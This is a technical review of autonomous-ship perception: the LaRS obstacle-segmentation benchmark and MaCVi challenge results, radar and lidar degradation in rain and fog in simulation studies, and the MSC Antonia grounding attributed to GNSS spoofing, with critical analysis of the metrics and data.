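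The team recorded 1,354 of the images themselves and took 897 from online videos, which they found with searches such as "night-time boat ride" and "boat ride in the rain". The rest come from older datasets. To make the test harder, they ran an existing network, WaSR, on the videos and picked out frames in which it missed an obstacle or mistook a reflection for one. Software would therefore probably score higher on an ordinary trip than on LaRS. WaSR may also rank too low, since some images were chosen because it failed on them.

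LaRS covers more places than most datasets of its kind. Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer (2025) compared 25 datasets in *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation* and found that only nine, including LaRS, have images from more than four separate areas. But a third of the LaRS images come from one older dataset, MaSTr1325, which the survey lists as covering a single area.

A labelling company outlined the water, the sky, fixed obstacles such as shores and piers, and eight kinds of moving or floating obstacle. Of the roughly 21,000 moving or floating obstacles, 69% are boats or ships, 12% are buoys and 4% are swimmers. The team then corrected about 3,600 labelling errors. The labellers marked a region "ignore" if they could not reliably tell what it showed. Each labelled image comes with the nine video frames before it, so that developers can use motion.

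Each image has tags for the setting (river-like or open water), lighting, strength of reflections and roughness of the water. Eight further tags cover under-exposure, over-exposure, sun glitter, a dirty lens, wakes, rain, fog, and plants or debris. The tags record only that a condition is present, not the visibility in metres or the rainfall per hour, so "fog" can mean anything from a light haze to a nearly blank picture.

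The scoring rules for LaRS come from MODS, a 2021 benchmark on which Perš and Kristan also worked. MODS has about 100 video sequences, all recorded at sea. According to *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022), it scores detection twice, once over all the water in view and once within a "danger zone" of 15 m around the boat. The second score suits a small, slow craft, but a ship at 15 knots covers 15 m in two seconds. LaRS has no such zone, and its labels contain no distances.

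### How the scoring works

The first measure, water-edge accuracy, concerns fixed obstacles. It is the share of pixels that the detector labelled correctly in a narrow band along the true boundary between water and land.

For moving and floating obstacles, the software checks each labelled object in turn. If the detector marked more than 70% of the object's pixels as obstacle, the object counts as found, and otherwise as missed. Every separate patch of "obstacle" on what is really water counts as one false alarm. With $TP$ objects found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false alarms, the F1 score is

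$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Suppose an image contains five boats. The detector covers four of them well, covers only 60% of the fifth, which counts as a miss, and marks two patches of glitter as obstacles. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, precision is 4/6, or 67%, and F1 is 8/11, or 73%. These figures are very close to those of K-Net, the best of the 19 segmentation networks in the original tests.

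A useless detector can get a high F1 score, as Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025) point out in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*. If it labels the whole picture "obstacle", it finds every boat and produces only one false alarm. With the LaRS average of 5.2 moving or floating obstacles per image, its F1 would be about 91, higher than any real entry. The organisers therefore multiply F1 by the mean overlap between predicted and true areas for water, sky and obstacles. This detector has zero overlap for water and sky, so its combined score cannot exceed about 30. The best real detectors have an overlap of about 98%, so the correction hardly affects their ranking.

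The rules also let one large patch over two neighbouring boats count as two boats found. That is good enough to make an autonomous boat stop, but tracking software has to distinguish the two boats and work out where each one is going. A separate "panoptic" task tests whether software can outline and classify each object individually.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 challenge, 16 teams entered the main segmentation task. The winner, WaterFormer, found 88.0% of the obstacles, compared with 80.4% for K-Net in 2023. Its developers trained it to treat fixed and moving obstacles as separate classes, which Kiefer and colleagues consider the likely reason for its success. However, WaterFormer processes only 1.7 images per second on a powerful graphics card, so a second task requires at least 30 images per second on a small onboard computer, the Luxonis OAK4. The 2026 challenge repeated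 this second task but not the main one (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026, *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*).

The last column below estimates false alarms from precision and recall, assuming that the test images contain the average number of obstacles.

| Model | Year | Hardware | Obstacles missed (%) | Precision (%) | F1 | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
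| K-Net | 2023 | No limit | 19.6 | 67.6 | 73.4 | about 2.0 |
| WaterFormer | 2025 | No limit | 12.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 | about 1.0 |
| WSFormer | 2025 | No limit | 20.2 | 82.9 | 81.3 | about 0.9 |
| RSOS-Net | 2025 | OAK4 | 32.1 | 66.4 | 67.1 | about 1.8 |
| DSOS-Net | 2026 | OAK4 | 30.3 | 62.6 | 66.0 | about 2.2 |

Even the best model makes about one false alarm per image. A ship could not brake or turn for each one, so its software would have to check detections over several frames or against radar.

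The models that run fast enough on the small computer miss nearly a third of the obstacles, and the 2026 winner did not beat the 2025 winner's combined score. One reason for the gap is that the onboard computer works with rounded 8-bit numbers. The PIDNet-S team, which came second in 2026, found that this rounding cut the mean overlap of two other network types by 67% to 82%. One was SegFormer, the runner-up in the original LaRS tests. A model's score on a graphics card can therefore be almost useless for predicting how well it will work on the boat's computer.

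A model that misses more obstacles can also rank higher. DSOS-Net's developer submitted an earlier version that missed 21.8% of obstacles and a later one that missed 30.3%. The later version ranked higher, with a combined score of 61.9 against 61.5, because it made about 18 fewer false alarms per hundred real obstacles. The earlier version is probably the better choice for a ship if a second sensor can filter out false alarms.

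In the panoptic task, where scores run from 0 to 100, the 2025 winner scored 53.9 and the 2026 winner 53.5. PanSR, a model that the organisers entered outside the competition, scored 57.3 in both years. The 2026 winner scored 95.8 on water, sky and fixed obstacles but only 37.7 on moving and floating ones. Part of this low score comes from detecting an object but misidentifying its type, such as calling a rowing boat a ship, which matters much less than missing the object. In the 2023 tests, one component of the best panoptic network's score rose from about 30 to 45 when Žust and colleagues ignored the object's type.

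### Where the errors concentrate

Methods perform worst on small objects in every edition. In the 2026 panoptic results, the smallest size group has the most objects and the lowest detection rate, and the competitors fall furthest behind PanSR in this group. In the original paper, panoptic scores drop almost to zero for very small obstacles, partly because a slight shift in the predicted outline greatly reduces its overlap with the annotated one.

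In the 2023 tests, detection also fell sharply at night and in strong reflections, but only slightly at dusk and in moderate reflections. Of the eight tagged conditions, rain, dirty lenses, and plants or debris gave the worst results, while sun glitter, wakes and fog gave the best. River scenes were harder than open water, perhaps because rivers have more reflections and more varied backgrounds.

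The result for dirty lenses differs from the synthetic tests, in which YOLOv8n kept 98.3% of its performance behind computer-made raindrops. The two results are not directly comparable because the models, scenes and scores differ, and a real dirty lens may carry salt or smears and often comes with rain. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the synthetic figure until someone has tested the same detector on both real and synthetic images.

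The good result in fog may have the same cause as in WUTDet, where fog probably hid the hardest ships from the labellers as well as the detectors. F1 also leaves out some serious errors, because it counts only moving and floating obstacles. In one lightly foggy scene, several networks, including K-Net, labelled a large landmass as water while the boat was heading for land. This would barely change F1. Only the water-edge accuracy and the overlap would reflect the error.

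Two approaches have helped in difficult conditions. A version of WaSR that also uses earlier frames did better at night than the single-frame version, although the two were almost equal overall. The 2026 panoptic winner beat PanSR at night and in rain, fog, over-exposure and heavy reflections. It builds on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained on a huge number of unlabelled pictures. This extensive training seems to help with bad light and weather, while PanSR's specialised design helps with small objects.

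### Thermal cameras and combined sensors at night

A thermal camera is the obvious way to detect objects in the dark. The 2026 workshop included a thermal detection task with 704 training images and 381 test images from German, British and Dutch waters. The winner reached an mAP50 of 82.7, compared with 63.1 for the organisers' standard detector. Small objects were again the main weakness. About 63% of the labelled objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, and the median buoy or other navigational object measures about 8 by 19 pixels.

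The winning score overstates what a ship could achieve. The winner combined six models and needed two to three minutes per image, long enough for a ship at 15 knots to cover at least half a mile. It was also trained on the test images, using its own predictions as labels, but a ship's detector can't be trained in advance on the scenes it will encounter. The third-placed entry is more realistic, with an mAP50 of 80.7 at about 1.5 images per second. Its largest improvement came from correcting inconsistent labels for wind turbines.

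This task cannot show whether thermal cameras work better than colour cameras in the dark, because nobody scored colour images of the same scenes. Kiefer and colleagues report the results by object type and size, but not by light or weather.

A second task in 2026 does compare day with night, using MULTIAQUA, a dataset with matching colour, thermal and lidar data. Three teams trained their models on daytime scenes, and the organisers tested the models on separate scenes from both day and night. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true areas for moving and floating obstacles.

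| Model | Day (%) | Night (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference model | 70.1 | 37.0 |
| GatedMemorySAM | 78.8 | 35.4 |
| Adapted MFNet-SAM-LoRA | 70.3 | 7.4 |
| Modified DustNet | 60.7 | 13.5 |

All three teams had thermal and lidar data, which hardly depend on daylight, and still lost more than half of their daytime overlap. This is probably because a network trained only on daytime data learns to rely on the colour image and keeps doing so when that image is nearly black. The GatedMemorySAM team countered this by darkening training images, adding noise and sometimes replacing one sensor's data. They report that this simulated night nearly doubled their overall night score. Because the test used real darkness, this is good evidence that artificially degrading training data can help. But the challenge report does not give the number of images in either set, so the size of the random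 error is unknown.

The 2025 and 2026 challenges did not use radar. *WaterScenes* (2023) pairs camera images taken on the water with data from a radar that measures height and speed as well as distance and direction. WSFormer was trained mainly on WaterScenes and then adapted to LaRS. It was the best of the leading 2025 models at night and in rain, fog, glitter and heavy reflections. Because it used only camera images in the LaRS test, this result is some evidence that varied training images help, but it does not show whether radar helps.

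Researchers would have to record the same boats in the same fog with colour cameras, thermal cameras and radar to compare the sensors fairly, and report the share of boats each sensor detects at each distance. The MaCVi results contain no such comparison, and Liu and colleagues list benchmarks for restricted visibility among the field's open problems.

### How few images show bad conditions

Žust and colleagues counted 3,849 daylight images among the 4,006 in LaRS, along with 111 taken at dawn or dusk and 46 at night. Kiefer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that rain and fog each occur in less than 5% of images. Only four of the eight condition tags are that rare, with 23, 44, 70 and 105 images, so at most 105 images can show fog and at most 105 can show rain. It is not known how many of these show dense fog or heavy rain. LaRS has no separate tags for spray or snow, and apparently only 10 images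 show rough water.

Part of the reason is that, according to the dataset's documentation, team members recorded their own videos during their holidays, and people who post boat trips online also tend to go out in good weather.

The test set contains 30% of the images. The team balanced it for resolution, reflections and scene type, but not for lighting or weather. If night scenes are spread evenly across the dataset, the test set has about 14 of them, with some 70 moving or floating obstacles. For a detector that finds 70% of these obstacles, the standard error would be between 5 percentage points (if each obstacle is found or missed independently) and 12 (if all obstacles in an image are found or missed together). A gap of ten points between two detectors at night could therefore easily be due to chance. Even if a detector found all 70, the result would establish with 95% confidence only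 that it misses fewer than about 4% of such obstacles.

### From small boats to large ships

LaRS mostly shows the view from small craft. Its search terms included "canal tour" and "polar kayaking", and the Ljubljana group's earlier work also used small boats. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (2015), which introduced a forerunner of MODS, describes a camera 0.7 m above the water on a boat that stayed within 200 m of the shore. From that height, another boat rises above the horizon and stands out against the sky or land. From a ship's bridge 30 m up, a small boat one nautical mile away lies about 0.8 degrees below the horizon, with only waves behind it, and covers a few pixels.

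The effect of fog also depends on distance. By the haze formula, if 80% of an object's light gets through 100 m of haze, only 1.6% gets through a nautical mile of it. A detector could find every boat at 100 m and have almost no chance of finding one at a nautical mile, yet an image containing boats at both distances would carry a single "fog" tag.

A ship's operator would need detection rates by distance. The 2025 workshop came closest to providing these, with a task limited to buoys. Its 2,268 test images had true distances calculated from satellite positions and charts. The two best models had an mAP50 of about 73 to 74 and misjudged distance by just over 50 m on average, or about 15%. The published results do not separate clear weather from fog.

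LaRS is more informative about short-range work, such as a ferry approaching its berth, a barge on a canal or a small survey boat near the shore. Some of its findings should also hold for larger ships, since a dirty lens or over-exposure degrades the image at any distance from the other vessel.

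## Rain and fog in a simulated harbour: the Texas A&amp;M and American Bureau of Shipping framework

In March 2026, a team at Texas A&M University published a simulation that follows the effect of bad weather through to the ship's course, whereas an image benchmark measures only the detector's output. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society that inspects ships and writes technical standards for them, supported the project.

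In the simulation, rain and fog weaken the radar echoes from other ships. This makes their measured positions and velocities less certain, so the calculated closest point of approach fluctuates and the collision-avoidance software reacts too early. The framework also contains depth data for major US ports, which it uses to treat shallow water as a fixed obstacle and to calculate wave forces on the hull.

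### How much of the echo is lost

Raindrops absorb and scatter radio waves. Engineers state the loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold drop in power. The framework draws on formulas from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), the loss per kilometre is

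$$\gamma = k R^{\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and $k$ and $\alpha$ depend on the radio frequency and the polarisation. X-band ship radars work at about 9.4 GHz. For a horizontally polarised wave at 10 GHz, the table gives $k = 0.01217$ and $\alpha = 1.2571$, so rain of 100 mm/h costs

$$0.01217 \times 100^{1.2571} \approx 4.0 \text{ dB per kilometre.}$$

At 9 GHz the loss is 3.2 dB. These values are for one direction, and a radar wave crosses the rain twice. For a ship 7 km away, the total loss at 10 GHz is therefore 56 dB, twice the one-way loss of 28 dB, which leaves less than a 300,000th of the echo's power.

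The loss depends heavily on the radar band. At 3 GHz, in the S-band, the same rain weakens the signal by 0.04 dB per kilometre, or 0.6 dB over the round trip.

Fog barely weakens radar signals at these frequencies. ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) gives the loss per kilometre as a coefficient times the density of liquid water in the air. Fog with 0.5 grams of water per cubic metre cuts visibility to about 50 m and would blind a camera, but it weakens a 10 GHz radar signal by less than 0.05 dB per kilometre. Nearly all the radar loss in the framework's tests must therefore come from the rain.

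### From a weak echo to an uncertain position

What matters to a radar is the ratio of the echo's power to the background noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In its standard form, the radar equation with weather loss is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{P G^2 \lambda^2 \sigma}{(4\pi)^3 d^4\, k_B T B} \times 10^{-2\gamma d/10}.$$

Here $P$ is the transmitted power, $G$ the antenna gain, $\lambda$ the wavelength and $B$ the bandwidth. The noise power is $k_B T B$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the noise temperature. The radar cross-section $\sigma$ is an area that describes how strongly the target reflects. The last factor is the two-way weather loss over the distance $d$ in kilometres.

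The usual textbook formulas for the errors in distance and speed are

$$\delta_d = \frac{c}{2B}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{SNR}}}, \qquad \delta_v = \frac{\lambda}{2 t}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{SNR}}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the dwell time, for which the beam rests on the target. The framework's standard radar has a bandwidth of 20 MHz and a dwell time of 8 milliseconds. This gives $c/2B = 7.5$ m and, at 10 GHz, $\lambda/2t \approx 1.9$ m/s. A loss of 20 dB makes both errors ten times larger.

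### Three container ships off Los Angeles

The team ran its tests in a model of the Port of Los Angeles measuring about 23 by 23 km. The encounter came from the Imazu problem, a set of 22 standard encounters with one to three other vessels, which researchers use to compare collision-avoidance software. Fixed encounters make results comparable, but the designer chooses them in advance, whereas other researchers run automated searches for dangerous scenarios.

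In the encounter used here, one ship crosses the autonomous ship's path from the right and another approaches it head-on from 7 km away. All three are 175 m container ships travelling at 10 m/s, about 19 knots. The starting positions imply that they would all reach the same point after 350 seconds if none of them turned. Only the autonomous ship can turn, because the other two follow fixed courses.

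The ideal weather has no rain or fog and 0.5 m waves. The moderate level has 50 mm/h of rain, fog with 0.25 grams of water per cubic metre and 1 m waves. The severe level has 100 mm/h of rain, fog with 0.5 grams per cubic metre and 1.5 m waves. The team then repeated the severe case with a stronger radar (25 kW and 30 dB of antenna gain, against the standard 10 kW and 26 dB) and a weaker one (7 kW and 22 dB). The radars also differed in bandwidth and dwell time.

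| Weather and radar | Closest distance to crossing ship (m) | Closest distance to head-on ship (m) | Speed control error (m/s) | Heading control error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, standard | 606 | 701 | 1.1 | 0.343 |
| Moderate, standard | 607 | 784 | 1.1 | 0.350 |
| Severe, standard | 610 | 1,137 | 1.4 | 0.355 |
| Severe, stronger | 606 | 771 | 1.3 | 0.347 |
| Severe, weaker | 605 | 1,089 | 1.5 | 0.412 |

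With the standard radar, the error in the other ships' positions rose from about 0.1 m in ideal weather to about 60 m in severe weather, and the velocity error rose from 0.02 to 15 m/s. Both errors shrank as the ships came closer. The autonomous ship's largest change of heading grew from 31.5 to 55 degrees.

The moderate weather had little effect, which fits the formulas. Rain of 50 mm/h weakens the signal by about 23 dB over the round trip at 10 GHz, which would increase the position error about fifteenfold, to only 1.5 m. Doubling the rainfall weakens the signal by another 32 dB and makes the error about 40 times larger. An operating limit based on the moderate result could therefore be badly wrong for heavier rain.

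### Why passing further away is a bad sign here

In severe weather, the ship turned too early in response to bad data, so it passed the head-on vessel at 1,137 m instead of 701 m. The larger distance therefore does not show that the ship was safer.

The software decides when to act from its estimates of DCPA and TCPA. The head-on ship starts 7 km away and approaches at 20 m/s, so the true TCPA is 350 seconds. The calculated TCPA drops to 200 seconds if the measured closing speed is 15 m/s too high, and rises to 1,400 seconds if it is 15 m/s too low. The 60 m position error changes the TCPA by only 3 seconds. A sideways velocity error of 15 m/s would be as disruptive as the error in closing speed, because it would change the DCPA from zero to 4,200 m.

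Because the estimates fluctuated so much, the collision-avoidance trigger switched on intermittently, at 20.15, 21.55, 22.35 and 29.75 seconds, although the other ships were still outside the nominal collision zone. The team writes that this uncertainty, not deliberate planning, caused the larger separation, and that unnecessary turns could be dangerous in dense traffic. Such turns could also confuse other crews. Rule 8 of the collision regulations calls for course changes large enough for others to notice and warns against a succession of small ones.

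The passing distance is thus a poor measure of how well the ship senses its surroundings. It would rank the weak radar in severe rain (1,089 m) above the strong one (771 m). A better test would count false triggers and unnecessary turns, and measure how much time is left when the ship reacts to a real danger.

The flicker may also be fairly easy to reduce. A tracker that averages 25 independent measurements cuts the random error to a fifth, and software can require an alarm to persist for several seconds before the ship turns. Both methods delay the response to a real danger, so they need testing too. The table gives a single value for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Because the radar errors are random, the 48 m difference between the standard and weak radars could be due to chance.

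### A position error that implies no detection

The error formula also shows how strong the echo must have been. With $c/2B = 7.5$ m, an error of 60 m requires

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{7.5}{60}\right)^2 \approx 0.008,$$

or −21 dB. The noise is then about 128 times stronger than the echo. The same calculation for the 0.1 m error in ideal weather gives 34 to 35 dB, so the weather must have removed about 56 dB.

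This matches the two-way rain loss at 10 GHz over 7 km; the one-way loss would be far too small. The velocity figures also agree: the speed formula gives 15 m/s at −21 dB, as reported, and 0.025 m/s at 34 to 35 dB, against the reported 0.02. The radar equation gives 36 dB in clear air for a target with a cross-section of 1,000 m² and no other losses. The numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but they imply that the radar still measures a ship whose echo it could hardly detect.

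A radar needs an SNR of about 13 dB to detect a steady target 90% of the time with one false alarm per million looks. Raising the SNR from −21 dB to that level would take 34 dB of processing gain, equivalent to adding 2,500 pulses perfectly. At a typical rate of 3,000 pulses per second, an 8 millisecond dwell contains only 24 pulses, which provide at most 14 dB. A gain large enough for reliable detection would also shrink the position error, so a 60 m error is inconsistent with reliable detection. Even if the reported 60 m is an extreme value, say three standard deviations, rather than a typical error, the SNR is still −11 or −12 dB.

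The formula also stops working at such low values. *Statistics of the MLE and Approximate Upper and Lower Bounds* explains why for the general problem of estimating when a signal arrives, which is how a radar measures distance.

According to this 2014 paper, the estimate gets drastically worse below a threshold SNR, until it could fall anywhere in the range searched. The 60 m figure comes from applying a formula for clear signals to a signal that has disappeared.

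With the same parameters, a radar with a detection threshold would usually show nothing for roughly the first two and a half minutes of the run, until the head-on ship was about 4 km away and its echo reached 13 dB. It would then measure the distance to within 1 or 2 m, with 200 seconds left before a collision. All four reported false triggers occur while the ship should still have been invisible to the radar. The more realistic danger in heavy rain is therefore late detection, but the simulation produces early false triggers instead.

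The 0.1 m error in ideal weather is also unrealistically small. The strongest reflection from a 175 m ship can come from different parts of the hull, so the ship's apparent position can shift by many metres even when the signal is strong.

### Lost targets, rain echoes and sea clutter

The radar model covers signal loss along the path, but not lost targets, rain echoes or sea clutter. The simulator takes each ship's position from the geometry of the scene and adds a random error that depends on the SNR, so it does not test a learned detector. The rain in its 3D images helps people inspect a run, but no camera software has to detect ships in those images.

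These omissions matter most for small craft. By the radar equation, the standard radar would detect a boat with a cross-section of 1 m² at about 4.5 km in clear air, but only at about one nautical mile in the severe rain. By the usual relation between rainfall and reflectivity, the rain inside one radar cell at that distance (7.5 m deep, 1 degree wide and 20 degrees high) would reflect about as much as a target of 5 to 10 m². The rain would probably hide the boat's echo, although filtering and circular polarisation can suppress some of the rain echoes. The tests include only container ships, so they do not cover this problem with small craft.

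Other maritime simulators also simplify their sensors. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) imitates a ship radar with a modified lidar model that turns at 36 revolutions per minute and reaches 5 km. *PyGemini* (2025) simulates lidar by tracing rays and drops some returns according to their strength, so its tracking software must handle missing data. A similar rule for weak radar echoes would fix the most serious problem in the Texas A&M model.

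### A detector trained on simulated fog and rain

In *Ship Detection in Maritime Scenes under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a learned detector. They recorded ships with lidar in clear weather, then altered the point clouds (sets of measured 3D points) to imitate fog and rain.

For fog, their software multiplies the power of each lidar echo by $e^{-2\alpha d}$, where $\alpha$ is the loss per metre, $d$ is the distance to the target, and the 2 accounts for the return trip. It also calculates the light that the fog reflects. If the fog's strongest reflection exceeds the ship's echo, the software moves the point from the ship into the fog, which creates a false point and removes a real one. Fog weakens lidar echoes far more than radar echoes. At a visibility of 300 m, about 0.03% of the lidar echo from a ship 400 m away survives, while an X-band radar loses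 almost nothing.

To simulate rain, the software weakens the echoes, adds random errors to the distances and removes points, more of them at long range. It does not simulate reflections from the raindrops. The distance error nearly reaches its maximum at 5 mm/h, so moderate rain and a cloudburst scatter the points by almost the same amount.

The team trained each of five detectors twice, once on clear data and once on a mixture of clear data and simulated weather. The table gives average precision for the ships that are easiest to see.

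| Detector | Cargo ships, clear training | Cargo ships, mixed training | Tour boats, clear training | Tour boats, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 68.3 | 62.7 | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| PointRCNN | 62.3 | 60.4 | 22.2 | 22.6 |
| PointPillar | 31.1 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 29.2 |
| CenterPoint | 52.1 | 53.1 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Ship Detector (the team's own) | 73.4 | 76.3 | 30.9 | 23.1 |

Training with simulated weather raised the score of the team's own detector by 3 points on cargo ships but lowered it by 8 on tour boats. Across the five detectors, it had no consistent benefit. After mixed training, two of the detectors have scores on the harder tour boats that are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

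The scores may not measure detection in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues write that the validation data come from the real world, and the test frames they describe are from the clear-weather set. But a caption for one of their follow-up experiments, which reports some of the same numbers, refers to testing on the adverse-weather dataset. If the test frames were clear, the table shows only how the extra training data affect detection in good weather.

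Limited graphics memory restricts the detector to at most 320 m ahead, about 40 seconds of travel at 15 knots, although the lidar reaches a nautical mile. The data also include speedboats, but cargo ships and tour boats make up 96.5% of the training examples, and the tables give no score for speedboats.

### Showing that a simulated sensor resembles the real one

Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated fog by eye. They compared a simulated point cloud with real ones from the same port on a foggy morning and at a clear noon, and found a similar thinning of distant points and similar noise around buildings. For rain, they had only recordings of different islands. A visual check can expose a crude mistake, but it cannot show whether the simulation removes 20% too many or too few points.

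The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) has published a more demanding procedure, *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024). The notes separate three questions: whether the theory behind a model suits its purpose, whether the code implements the theory correctly, and whether the results agree with real measurements. For the third, developers should choose the quantities to compare, the source of real data, a measure of the difference and the range of conditions covered. They should also set the largest acceptable error, with stricter limits where a wrong decision would do more harm.

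Several of the listed checks would apply to the harbour simulation. One is to repeat runs that contain random errors and examine the spread of the results. Another is to test extreme inputs and check whether the output is still plausible, which would have exposed the 60 m error at −21 dB. The most important is to predict a measurement and then make it in the field. The harbour runs compare simulated weather only with other simulated weather. The notes also warn that uncertainty grows when a model is used outside the conditions for which its developers validated it, and that simulation results "are not a substitute for testing".

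By contrast, *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a simulation study for cars, weakened the simulated lidar in bad weather but left the radar unchanged, because no validated model of radar degradation existed and studies on roads had found little effect from rain or fog. That choice is reasonable for a car, whose radar covers a few hundred metres, but would not be for an X-band radar operating through 7 km of heavy rain. The ITU formula is a sound starting point for the longer range, but it covers only the path loss and not how the radar's software processes a weak echo.

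Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, suggest checking a radar model at two levels. They compare the simulated sensor data directly with real data, then compare the object tracks that software produces from each. Both levels are necessary because a small difference in the raw data can affect the tracks more than a large one does.

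On a ship, such a check could start with a ferry that records its raw radar data on a regular route. Rain gauges along the way and the logged GNSS positions of cooperating vessels would provide the reference. In steady rain of 20 mm/h, the ITU formula predicts that the echo of a ship 7 km away should be about 7 dB weaker than in dry weather. The developers could check this prediction, and the number of missed sweeps and false echoes, against the recordings. They could then feed the real and simulated data into the same collision-avoidance software and compare the errors in DCPA and TCPA and when the trigger fires. The recordings would have to include small boats, which radar is most likely to miss, because a model that fits container ships could still be wrong for them.

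## False satellite positions and false AIS: the grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah while its AIS was broadcasting positions far from the ship. Ship-tracking companies soon blamed GNSS spoofing. The MSC Antonia was a conventional crewed ship, so the accident did not test autonomous software. But an autonomous ship's software could receive the same false data, with errors far larger than those caused by rain or fog.

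### What is known about the accident

The ship is 304 m long, dates from 2009 and can carry about 7,000 standard containers. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, it left its intended course and grounded in shallow water near the Eliza Shoals, with no injuries. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the salvage took over five weeks and the damage cost millions of dollars. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British unit that warns merchant ships of dangers, had published reports of GPS interference lasting several hours in the Red Sea.

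Some basic facts about the grounding are uncertain because they come from the corrupted data. Riviera and The Maritime Executive initially placed the ship about 100 nautical miles from Jeddah, but later accounts place it near the Eliza Shoals, close to the port. The 100-mile figure probably came from the false AIS broadcasts.

Sources disagree about the ship's voyage before the grounding. Inside GNSS reports that it sailed from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan, but this is an oil terminal, where a container ship would have little reason to call. MSC's published schedule had the ship travelling between Jeddah and King Abdullah Port, and a casualty notice, W.E. Cox's *New Casualty*, names Port Said as the last port. The Sudanese stop may therefore never have happened, since false positions can create records of port calls that were never made. Windward, an Israeli maritime intelligence company, found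 that 97% of the ships affected by spoofing in mid-June 2025 "jumped" onto land, which generated false port calls in Iran.

### Spoofing as the likely cause

Windward attributed the grounding to spoofing within three days. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Pole Star Global, another tracking company, reached the same conclusion two days later. Pole Star called the interference "jamming" but described spoofing.

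The best evidence of outside interference came later, in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026), which reports that ships off Port Sudan had already shown the same false straight tracks in January 2025. The latitudes match MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place, or about 1 m. On 21 January, the bulk carrier Charmous jumped onto such a line, and at least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times, which a faulty receiver on one ship cannot explain. However, the description of the match is not entirely consistent, because the Charmous track ran northeast, so it cannot have stayed at one latitude.

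How the false positions led to the grounding is less certain. AIS data show the position the ship broadcast, but not what the officers were looking at or what the autopilot was following. Down To Earth's article, by a doctoral researcher, says the ship seemed to its navigators to have jumped hundreds of miles south, which disoriented them. That is plausible, but the article cites no crew testimony. A smaller, more believable error before or after the large jumps could also have led the ship onto the shoal. The ship's voyage data recorder should be able to settle the question.

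MSC has not publicly confirmed spoofing, and Inside GNSS describes the source of the signals as unconfirmed. Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* states as fact that GPS jamming caused the grounding, which goes further than the published evidence. The ship's receiver was very likely spoofed. Spoofing was probably also the main cause of the accident, but this is unproven.

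### What the accident can show about an autonomous ship

An autonomous ship could reject a jump of this size with a single line of code, because moving 300 km in one minute would take a speed of nearly 10,000 knots. Software also would not become disoriented, as a crew might.

Continuing to navigate afterwards is harder. When interference lasts several hours, the ship has to estimate its position from its compass and its speed through the water, which is called dead reckoning. An unknown current of half a knot would put this estimate off by two nautical miles after four hours, which is too much near a reef. A crew can correct the estimate with bearings of landmarks, radar distances to the coast and the depth of the water. An autonomous ship needs software that does the same, and this software needs to be tested with false signals that last as long as they do at sea.

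The comparison with crews shouldn't overstate how well prepared they are, though. In the interviews that Down To Earth describes, mariners said many ships have no clear procedure for such an incident and that they would have to improvise.

### How common the interference is

Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched the AIS reports of over 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software flagged a position if it lay on land, implied a speed above 60 knots or was more than 5 km from the position predicted by a Kalman filter. An episode began when at least 70% of a ship's positions within 30 minutes were implausible, and ended after two hours without an implausible position.

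For each episode, the software then drew a line from the last good position before it to the first good position after it, and looked for places where the lines of several ships crossed. This step filters out cases of faulty transponders and of crews falsifying their own AIS data, since those usually affect one ship at a time.

The team found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes, and 31 hotspots. They see strong evidence of spoofing in 22 of the hotspots, 13 of which match outside reports of interference. In 22 busy ports without reported spoofing, the software flagged at most 1% of ships, so it produces few false alarms. The grading of hotspots is more debatable. One of the nine strong-evidence hotspots without outside reports, in the North Sea and Baltic, was a single short event with no regular shape, and the team describes irregular tracks as the hardest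 to distinguish from harmless faults.

The figure of 2,663 ships is a low estimate because the criteria are strict. At the peak in the Gulf of Mexico, the count rises from 13 ships to 1,196 if it includes every ship with at least one implausible position. The method also cannot detect errors below 5 km, but an error of 500 m can run a ship aground and is much harder for a crew or a computer to notice than a larger one.

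Windward has published more recent counts, which PortNews reports as 5,131 jamming incidents a day and 124,235 affected ships in the third quarter of 2026. Windward is a commercial source, and its figures are difficult to compare over time. It counted over 13,000 affected ships in the second quarter of 2025 but only about 6,700 in the fourth, so the latest figure would be an 18-fold increase in three quarters. The war in Iran explains some of the increase, but a change in how Windward counts ships probably contributed.

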